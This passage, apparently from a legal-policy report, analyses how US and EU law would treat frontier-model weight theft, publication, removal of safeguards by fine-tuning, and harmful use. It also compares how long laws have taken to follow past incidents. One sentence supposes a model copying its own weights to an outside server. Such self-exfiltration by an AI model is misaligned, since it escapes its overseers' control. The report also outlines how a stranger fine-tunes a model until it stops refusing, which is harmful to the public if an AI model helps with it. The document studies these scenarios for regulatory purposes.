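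Chhabria had ruled earlier that prosecutors did not need to show that a foreign government had sponsored the theft, according to Courthouse News, but they did have to show that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Some of their clearest evidence came from later in 2023, when he applied to a Chinese government-backed talent programme. In his application, quoted by the U.S. Department of Justice, he promised to help China match international levels of computing infrastructure. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026) concludes that timing, and even a defendant's ineptitude, can undermine proof of intent. An engineer who copied weights first and looked for a foreign government to buy them later might escape the espionage charge in the same way. The Justice Department is appealing.

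Ding received 12 months less a day, although the standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Federal sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on the owner's financial loss, which is a poor measure for dangerous model weights. A stolen hacking model might cost its developer few sales and still do the public great harm.

Prosecution is harder when the thief is abroad. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old espionage case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned group (Sidley, *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*). The government can impose sanctions without a trial, and these may freeze a company's American assets, but they can't retrieve a stolen file. In October it sanctioned five Chinese companies that it linked to Ding (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*,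 2026). One of them, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, denied having invested in Ding's company (The Straits Times, *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*).

Two other situations are untested. Someone who leaked weights on principle could argue that they sought no economic benefit for anyone, though prosecutors could point to the companies that would download the weights. If a model copied its own weights to an outside server, prosecutors would have to find a person or organisation with the required intent.

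The victim company can sue the thief under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. SB 53 requires the company to report the theft only if somebody is hurt, and the EU's code of practice requires a report only if the company has signed the code.

### Hosted access and publication

When the company offers hosted access, SB 53 requires it to publish a transparency report and forbids it from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law does not require the model to refuse requests for attack code. Foreign customers normally do not need an export licence, but another letter like the one to Anthropic could change that immediately. In the EU, the Commission can enforce the duties on systemic risk.

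No American law forbids the company to publish the weights, but if its own plan had promised to withhold the weights of any model this capable, publishing them could bring a penalty under SB 53. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous to release openly. The EU would require a risk assessment before publication, but not approval.

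Publication also ends trade secret protection. In January 2026 a federal judge dismissed a woman's claim that OpenAI had taken ideas she developed in its public AI tool. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* explains that she had voluntarily shared them with a company that owed her no duty of confidentiality. The ruling does not bind other courts and did not concern weights, but publishing weights gives up secrecy much more clearly than sharing ideas with one company.

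### A stranger removes the safeguards

A stranger downloads the weights, fine-tunes the model until it stops refusing requests, and posts the new version. Suppose the fine-tuning takes 10^21 operations, or 1/300,000 of the computing power used in the original training. The stranger is probably not a frontier developer under SB 53, which defines one by the computing power they have used or intend to use. The fine-tuning is also far below the EU's threshold for modifications, which is one-third of the original training compute, or 10^26 operations here.

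The law on weapons instructions could apply if the stranger intended the model to help with a violent crime, but it does not cover hacking. If the stranger had no criminal purpose and did not know of anyone else's, removing the safeguards was probably not an offence.

### Harmful use and the developer's liability

Another person uses the modified model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The attacker has committed computer intrusion and perhaps homicide. The developer probably has no duty to report the death under SB 53, because one death is far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. The patient's family can still sue the developer for negligence or under product liability law.

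In a negligence claim, the family must show that the developer owed the patient a duty of care, acted carelessly and thereby caused the death. The main difficulty is that someone else committed a crime between the developer's conduct and the death. Courts are more willing to hold a defendant responsible for another person's crime if it was foreseeable, especially if the defendant had a specific warning.

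According to a complaint filed in April 2026 and quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), OpenAI's automated system flagged a user for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated his account, but an employee restored it the next day. The user's former girlfriend later reported him for stalking her, and she says that OpenAI promised to act but did nothing. Her claims in Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) include negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person when the supplier knows, or should know, that the person is likely to misuse it. This theory could work for hosted access if she can prove the facts. It fits published weights badly, because the developer does not know who downloads them. The hospital patient's family would have to argue that publishing the weights at all was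 careless, and the risk assessments that SB 53 made the developer publish might help to show what it had foreseen.

Under strict product liability, the family does not have to prove carelessness, but it must show that a defective product caused the harm. A product can be defective because of its design or its warnings. In California, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or if its risks outweigh its benefits. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over their son's suicide, rely on the first test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that someone altered the product in an unforeseeable way. That defence looks weak for open weights, because developers know that people strip out safeguards.

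Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. In May 2025 a Florida federal judge let design and warning claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies proceed. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the ruling left the question open, and the parties settled before the court reached the merits. In the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California judge coordinated a group of suits against OpenAI, but that order was procedural. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) puts the number of suits at twelve. An April 2026 ruling on two suits over a murder-suicide was also procedural. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the judge decided only that both suits could continue at the same time.

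In the lawsuits closest to the hospital example, survivors and victims' families argue that ChatGPT shares responsibility for the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied in October that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). On 25 November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss amended versions of the suits (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). A ruling for the plaintiffs would help the patient's family, though the shooting suits concern a hosted model.

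Other rulings favour developers. In a case about an HIV drug, California's Supreme Court expressed "significant doubts" that someone injured by a product without a defect can sue its maker for negligence, according to Mondaq's *No Duty To Innovate*. One justice thought that some such claims might survive. A New York federal court held in December 2025 that product liability requires physical injury, so a bank that lost only money to hackers might have no claim under New York law.

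Developers can also invoke free speech as a defence. The Ninth Circuit protected the publisher of a mushroom guide whose errors led two readers to poison themselves, as *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* from the free-speech group FIRE recounts. A model's advice on virology resembles the contents of a book, but the defence is weaker when an agent carries out the hack itself. FIRE accepts that the First Amendment may apply differently to agents.

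Public authorities can also sue. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer laws, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). Those suits concern children and other vulnerable users and do not test liability for hacking.

### Changing one fact

If the company were smaller, with $400 million in revenue, SB 53 would not require it to publish a plan or summarize internal risks. It would still have to publish a basic transparency report and report critical incidents, but SB 53's penalties apply only to large developers. California might try to enforce these duties through its unfair competition law. The EU's duties would stay the same, because they do not depend on revenue.

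If the model were trained with less compute, at 8 × 10^25 operations, it would fall outside SB 53 but remain well above the EU threshold. Below 10^25, its developer would have only the EU's lighter duties unless the Commission designated the model. Trade secret and tort law would apply as before.

SB 53 does not exempt foreign companies, but California would struggle to collect a penalty from one with no assets in the United States. Victims would have the same trouble collecting damages, and would first have to persuade an American court that it had jurisdiction over the company. The EU's duties apply to any developer that offers its model in the EU.

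Once the weights are public, the duty to describe security no longer covers them, because it applies only to unreleased weights, and taking them is not theft of a trade secret. Almost all the remaining law concerns what people do with the model. If a rival had published an equally dangerous model instead, SB 53 would still apply to the company's own model, because the statute disregards dangerous information available elsewhere only if the source is not another foundation model.

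The table is based on the original facts and three assumptions: the company also offers the model in the EU, neither the company nor the stranger intends or knows of a particular crime, and Commerce has not sent the company a letter. The criminal law column refers to the thief in the third row and the attacker in the last.

| Stage | SB 53 | Federal criminal law | Export rules | Negligence and product liability | EU AI Act |
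|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Subject to a duty | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Subject to a duty |
| Internal use | Subject to a duty | Not covered | Not covered | Open to later liability | Subject to a duty |
| Theft of the weights | Subject to a duty | Prohibited | Not covered | Open to later liability | Subject to a duty |
| Hosted access | Subject to a duty | Not covered | Not covered | Open to later liability | Subject to a duty |
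| Publication of the weights | Subject to a duty | Not covered | Not covered | Open to later liability | Subject to a duty |
| Modification by a stranger | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Open to later liability | Not covered |
| Harmful use (the hospital attack) | Not covered | Prohibited | Not covered | Open to later liability | Subject to a duty |

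## What shortens and what lengthens the delay

Between 1938 and 2026, the wait for an enforceable rule on a dangerous technology ranged from three days to more than thirty years. Each delay in the table ends when the first enforceable duty began, and the last column shows how much of the delay came after enactment.

| Law or order | Capability shown | Incident | Enacted | In force | First duty | Delay from capability | Delay from incident | After enactment |
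|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law | 1933 | Autumn 1937 | June 1938 | June 1938 | June 1938 | 5 years | 8 months | None |
| Japan's Sarin Act | June 1994 | March 1995 | April 1995 | May 1995 | May 1995 | 10 months | 6 weeks | 12 days |
| US law on bomb-making instructions | Before 1995 | April 1995 | August 1999 | August 1999 | August 1999 | Over 4 years | 4 years 4 months | None |
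| US fertiliser sales | April 1995 | April 1995 | December 2007 | December 2007 | None by November 2025 | Over 30 years | Over 30 years | Almost 18 years so far |
| US pathogen transfers | May 1995 | May 1995 | April 1996 | April 1996 | April 1997 | 23 months | 23 months | 12 months |
| US pathogen possession | May 1995 | Autumn 2001 | June 2002 | June 2002 | February 2003 | 7 years 9 months | 16 months | 8 months |
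| US computer crime law | Early 1970s | August 1983 | October 1984 | October 1984 | October 1984 | Over 10 years | 14 months | None |
| New Jersey gun files | May 2013 | None | November 2018 | November 2018 | November 2018 | 5 years 6 months | – | None |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, publishers | 2017 | October 2023 | May 2025 | May 2025 | May 2025 | Over 7 years | 19 months | None |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, platforms | 2017 | October 2023 | May 2025 | May 2025 | May 2026 | Over 8 years | 31 months | 12 months |
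| EU ban on image tools | 2017 | January 2026 | July 2026 | July 2026 | December 2026 | About 9 years | 11 months | 5 months |
| EU general-purpose AI rules | Late 2022 | None | June 2024 | August 2024 | August 2026 | 3 years 8 months | – | 26 months |
| California's SB 53 | October 2023 | None | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 26 months | – | 3 months |
| Order to Anthropic | June 2026 | June 2026 | No new statute | June 2026 | June 2026 | 3 days | 3 days or less | – |
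| US statute on DNA screening | 2002 | None | None | – | – | 24 years so far | – | – |
| US statute on frontier AI | October 2023 | July 2026 | None | – | – | 3 years so far | Almost 5 months so far | – |

Criminal bans usually bind people as soon as they take effect, while rules take longer if an agency has to write them or companies get time to prepare. More than half of the delay for the EU's rules on general-purpose AI came after the final vote. The wait for an American fertiliser rule has been longer than the wait for the statute that ordered it.

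Only the Sarin Act and the order to Anthropic took less time after an incident than the average lag of open-weight models.

### Why the table can't show that incidents cause laws

Most of the laws in the table followed an incident, but people remember many of these incidents partly because a law followed. Because of this selection problem, the table can't show how often incidents lead to laws. Even if nine out of ten safety laws came after an incident, nearly every incident might have led to a law, or only one in a hundred. To find out, a researcher would need a full list of incidents, including forgotten ones, and a record of what legislatures did after each. The Matsumoto attack and the explosion in West, Texas, show that deadly incidents may lead to no law, but they are hand-picked too.

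The researcher must also estimate how many laws would have passed without an incident. Curl and Rozenshtein's figures for 2025 imply that American states enacted about one in eight AI bills. When almost 150 new AI laws pass in a year, some will closely follow an incident by chance.

### Studies of shootings and disasters

Gun policy comes closest to a fair test. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, collected 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from the 50 US states between 1990 and 2014. They compared the change in a state's gun legislation after a mass shooting with the change in other states over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. The method assumes that where shootings happen does not depend on other factors that drive gun laws. There is good evidence for this assumption. Of 32 economic, demographic and policy variables,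 only unemployment predicted a shooting, and Yousaf (2021), in *Sticking to One's Guns*, also found shootings largely random among places of similar population.

A mass shooting led to about 15% more gun bills in the state the following year, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. The number of gun laws passed rose by about 9%, but this increase was not statistically significant. After a mass shooting, states with Republican legislatures passed more than twice as many laws loosening gun restrictions as they otherwise would have. Mass shootings had no significant effect on laws tightening restrictions, except when at least ten people were killed, and that result is based on only 11 observations.

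Luca and colleagues could use only 37% of the laws to judge the direction of change, because the people who classified them disagreed so often. Their method also misses any effect a shooting had on the whole country at once. Still, the study suggests that an AI incident may produce many bills but no restriction, and that a majority hostile to regulation might respond by protecting developers or preempting state laws. Members of Congress have introduced at least half a dozen bills since the Hugging Face attack, and none has become law, which is consistent with the study so far.

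Concentrated harm also attracted more attention from legislators. By one imprecise estimate, one death in a mass shooting had the same effect on the number of bills as about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides. If AI follows this pattern, thousands of small frauds would prompt fewer bills than one attack on a hospital.

Evidence from natural disasters gives less support to the idea that incidents drive policy. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, compared disasters in 85 countries from 2007 to 2011 with later changes in each country's policies for reducing disaster risk. They measured disasters against each country's long-term average, and policies by governments' own scores, from 1 to 5, on 22 goals. Sixty-three countries reported progress, but those with unusually frequent or severe disasters did not report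 more. Chile and Japan both suffered economic losses far above their averages. Chile's score rose by 0.85 points, while Japan's did not change, despite the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear accident.

This is weaker evidence about statutes than the gun study, because officials rated their own governments and the scores covered much more than legislation. But it is consistent with a remark by the privacy executive Simon MacDougall, in IAPP's *AI risks are here* (2026), that the biggest event is not always the one that drives new rules. For example, the 414s did little damage, but Congress passed a law after their break-ins.

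No published study appears to have tested in this way whether AI incidents lead to AI laws. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) studies nearly the reverse, comparing reported incidents involving self-driving cars in the six months before and after 17 events, including fatal crashes and new regulations. Two federal policies, from 2016 and 2017, had no detectable effect. Companies sometimes reacted much sooner than regulators could, as when Uber suspended its tests within nine days of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona.

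*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) found less AI policymaking in states where unemployment and inflation were rising, and more support for consumer protection among Democrats. *Regulating AI* (2026) counts 31 states with committees studying AI and cites a finding that states with such committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. The committees may not be the cause, since legislators who already want to regulate AI have more reason to set one up.

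A proper test would need a reliable list of AI incidents, and companies do not report all of them. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, perhaps partly because the reporting duty was unclear.

### Explanations that fit some cases and fail in others

Individual cases can show that a factor isn't enough to bring about legislation, but they can't prove that it speeds legislation up. Having a text ready helped Congress in 1938 and Japan in 1995, but complete texts on fertiliser sales and DNA screening have not become general binding rules. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected gun control advocates to have specific policies ready whenever a shooting made news. Having them ready would at least remove one source of delay.

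Failed prosecutions seem to speed up small corrections to the law. In 2018 a judge dismissed a ricin charge because of an outdated cross-reference in the statute. Congress had left the error in place since 2005 but corrected it in 2019. The judge had identified the exact words to change, and hardly anyone wanted to keep the mistake. A failed case does not always lead to a stricter law. After prosecutors stopped pursuing PGP's author, the government eventually loosened the encryption rules. No prosecutor appears to have brought and lost a case over an AI agent's intrusion, so Congress has no such ruling to respond to.

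Victims probably shorten the delay most when a ban would apply to the people who harmed them rather than to a product with many other users. The girls whose classmates made fake nudes of them helped get the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed, and *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) analyses 63 state laws on intimate images made with AI. But the deaths in Matsumoto and West did not produce a law by themselves, and California and the EU passed frontier AI laws without any victims to cite.

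Organised opposition better explains what AI laws leave out than whether they pass. Opponents of SB 53 got the audits removed but could not stop the bill. DNA manufacturers have asked for a screening mandate and still do not have one.

The fertiliser's lawful uses ruled out a simple ban, but lawful uses do not always cause a long delay. Medicines and pathogens have lawful users too, and Congress's rules for both took effect within two years of an incident. The FDA already dealt with drug companies, and by 2002 the CDC had a register of laboratories to build on. DHS would have had to create a register of everyone who buys or sells the fertiliser.

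Free-speech objections helped delay the law on bomb-making instructions for four years and narrowed it. But the fertiliser law, which faced no comparable objection, took about three times as long to pass. The TAKE IT DOWN Act also restricts speech, yet it passed the House almost unanimously. New Jersey's gun-file law stayed in force throughout the challenge to it.

Divided government is a poor explanation for the delay. Five of the seven laws in the table that Congress passed date from years between 1984 and 2007 when the president's party did not control both chambers. Control was usually divided in those decades, so the count doesn't show that division helps laws pass. Republicans held the presidency and both chambers throughout 2026 and passed no frontier AI law.

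An agency that already has the power to act can save the most time. Commerce restricted Anthropic's models three days after their release. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority used a 2016 European privacy law to force it offline there. But DHS has had power over fertiliser sales since 2007 and has never used it. Commerce could act by letter, while DHS had to finish a full rulemaking.

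### How drug law avoids a new statute for each drug

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts dangerous drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, covers drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. People may handle these drugs only for approved research. A chemist can slightly alter a banned molecule and sell a drug that isn't on any schedule. Adding each new drug through ordinary rulemaking is slow, so Congress created shortcuts.

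The first, from 1984, is temporary scheduling. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can put a drug in Schedule I if it finds this necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The order now lasts two years, with a possible third, while officials collect evidence for a permanent decision. The Supreme Court upheld Congress's delegation of this power in *Touby v. United States* (1991) because the law set clear enough limits on it.

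The Analogue Act of 1986 treats an unlisted drug as a Schedule I drug, without requiring an order, if sellers intend people to consume it and it is substantially similar to a listed drug in chemical structure and effect. This wording is vague, and in 1992 a federal judge in Colorado refused to apply it to one drug because experts disagreed about the similarity. In 2015 the Supreme Court made the Act less unfair to defendants by requiring prosecutors to prove that a defendant knew the drug was controlled or knew the features that made it an analogue. Cases under the Act are hard to prosecute, and the Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* adds that some drugs escape it because their effects are unpredictable.

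On 6 February 2018 the DEA used its temporary power to ban a whole class of drugs related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid painkiller. It defined the class by five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), the class contains thousands of substances, many with unknown effects, which apparently kept the DEA from making the ban permanent itself. Congress extended the ban at least six times and made it permanent in July 2025. An enforceable ban on these drugs was therefore in place more than seven years before the permanent statute, whereas the fertiliser statute came first and its rule never followed.

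The ban covers both too much and too little. GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a study by Congress's auditors, warned that the class could include substances with medical uses or no potential for abuse. The DEA had approved all 28 researchers who applied to study the class, but researchers complained about how long approval took. A letter in Human Rights Watch's *Groups Urge US to End Emergency Scheduling of Fentanyl-related Substances* (2021) argued that the ban would worsen mass incarceration and racial disparities. The definition also leaves out dangerous opioids that are chemically unrelated to fentanyl. The 2025 Act made research easier but applied mandatory minimum sentences to some offences and included no quick way to remove harmless substances from the ban.

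It isn't clear how well the ban worked. Senator Cassidy's office (2025), which wanted it made permanent, cited the DEA's view that it was an effective deterrent. The R Street Institute (2021), which opposed permanent control, said it had reduced neither deaths nor trafficking. GAO found that police and other officers came across fewer unlisted fentanyl analogues after 2018, but it did not determine why, and China had also banned the class in May 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* lists two criminal sentences for these substances in the 2019 fiscal year and 895 for fentanyl itself. The ban may have deterred chemists, or traffickers may have had little need for new molecules while ordinary fentanyl sold so well.

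### What the equivalent would be for AI

An AI version of temporary scheduling would let officials stop a model's release for a limited time if they found an imminent danger. FRONTIER's July text contains such a power. Officials would have to use it earlier than they do with drugs, before the weights are published. A ban can still reduce a drug's supply after the first sales because traffickers must keep making and selling it, but published weights need no further supplier.

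An AI analogue law would extend a restriction on one model to any other with substantially similar dangerous capabilities, including fine-tuned copies. Similarity would be even harder to judge than it is for drugs. A chemist can at least compare the structures of two molecules, whereas a model's score on hacking tasks depends on the tools, instructions and number of attempts that the testers allow. A developer might not know before release whether the law covered its model. Similarity is therefore too uncertain a basis for a prison sentence, but it could be enough to require the developer to submit the model for testing.

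Training compute thresholds already resemble the fentanyl class, which is defined by chemical structure, because both rely on something easier to check than the danger itself. A 2019 drug bill would instead have defined a class of opioids by how they act on the body, much as OpenAI wants to define frontier models by their capabilities.

Any such scheme would need a research exception with quick approval, because security workers need these models much as chemists need samples of banned drugs.

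### Sunset clauses and delegated thresholds

The evidence that sunset clauses make legislators reconsider a law is mixed. When Congress extended the fentanyl order in 2020, it ordered the GAO study, which came out just before the next deadline. Congress then kept extending the order, at least once in a government funding law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comparison of Proposed Legislation Concerning Fentanyl-Related Substances*. The permanent Act kept the DEA's definition. Congress renewed the Undetectable Firearms Act seven months after the Liberator appeared but did not address printable gun files. The chemical facility programme lapsed in 2023.

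Three examples are too few to be sure, but they suggest that an expiry date works better if the law also orders a study well before that date. If a restriction on model weights lapsed for even a month, a developer could publish a dangerous model before Congress renewed the law.

A delegated threshold lets an agency change a number that legislators would otherwise have to amend. AI develops quickly enough to justify this flexibility. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) notes that fewer than 100 days separated GPT-5 from GPT-5.1. However, there is little direct evidence of how delegated thresholds work for AI. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which concerns AI in robots and other machines, recommends testing revisable thresholds in particular industries and measuring how long institutions take to respond, but it reports no results.

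Drug law provides better evidence. While Congress debated the fentanyl class, the DEA kept adding individual analogues to the schedules. But delegation saves little time if every change requires a full rulemaking, which risks the ossification that Dickinson describes. The DEA could act in 2018 because Congress had given it a short procedure, specified the findings it had to make, and limited how long the order would last. An AI statute could do the same for its compute threshold, if the agency could lower the threshold as well as raise it.
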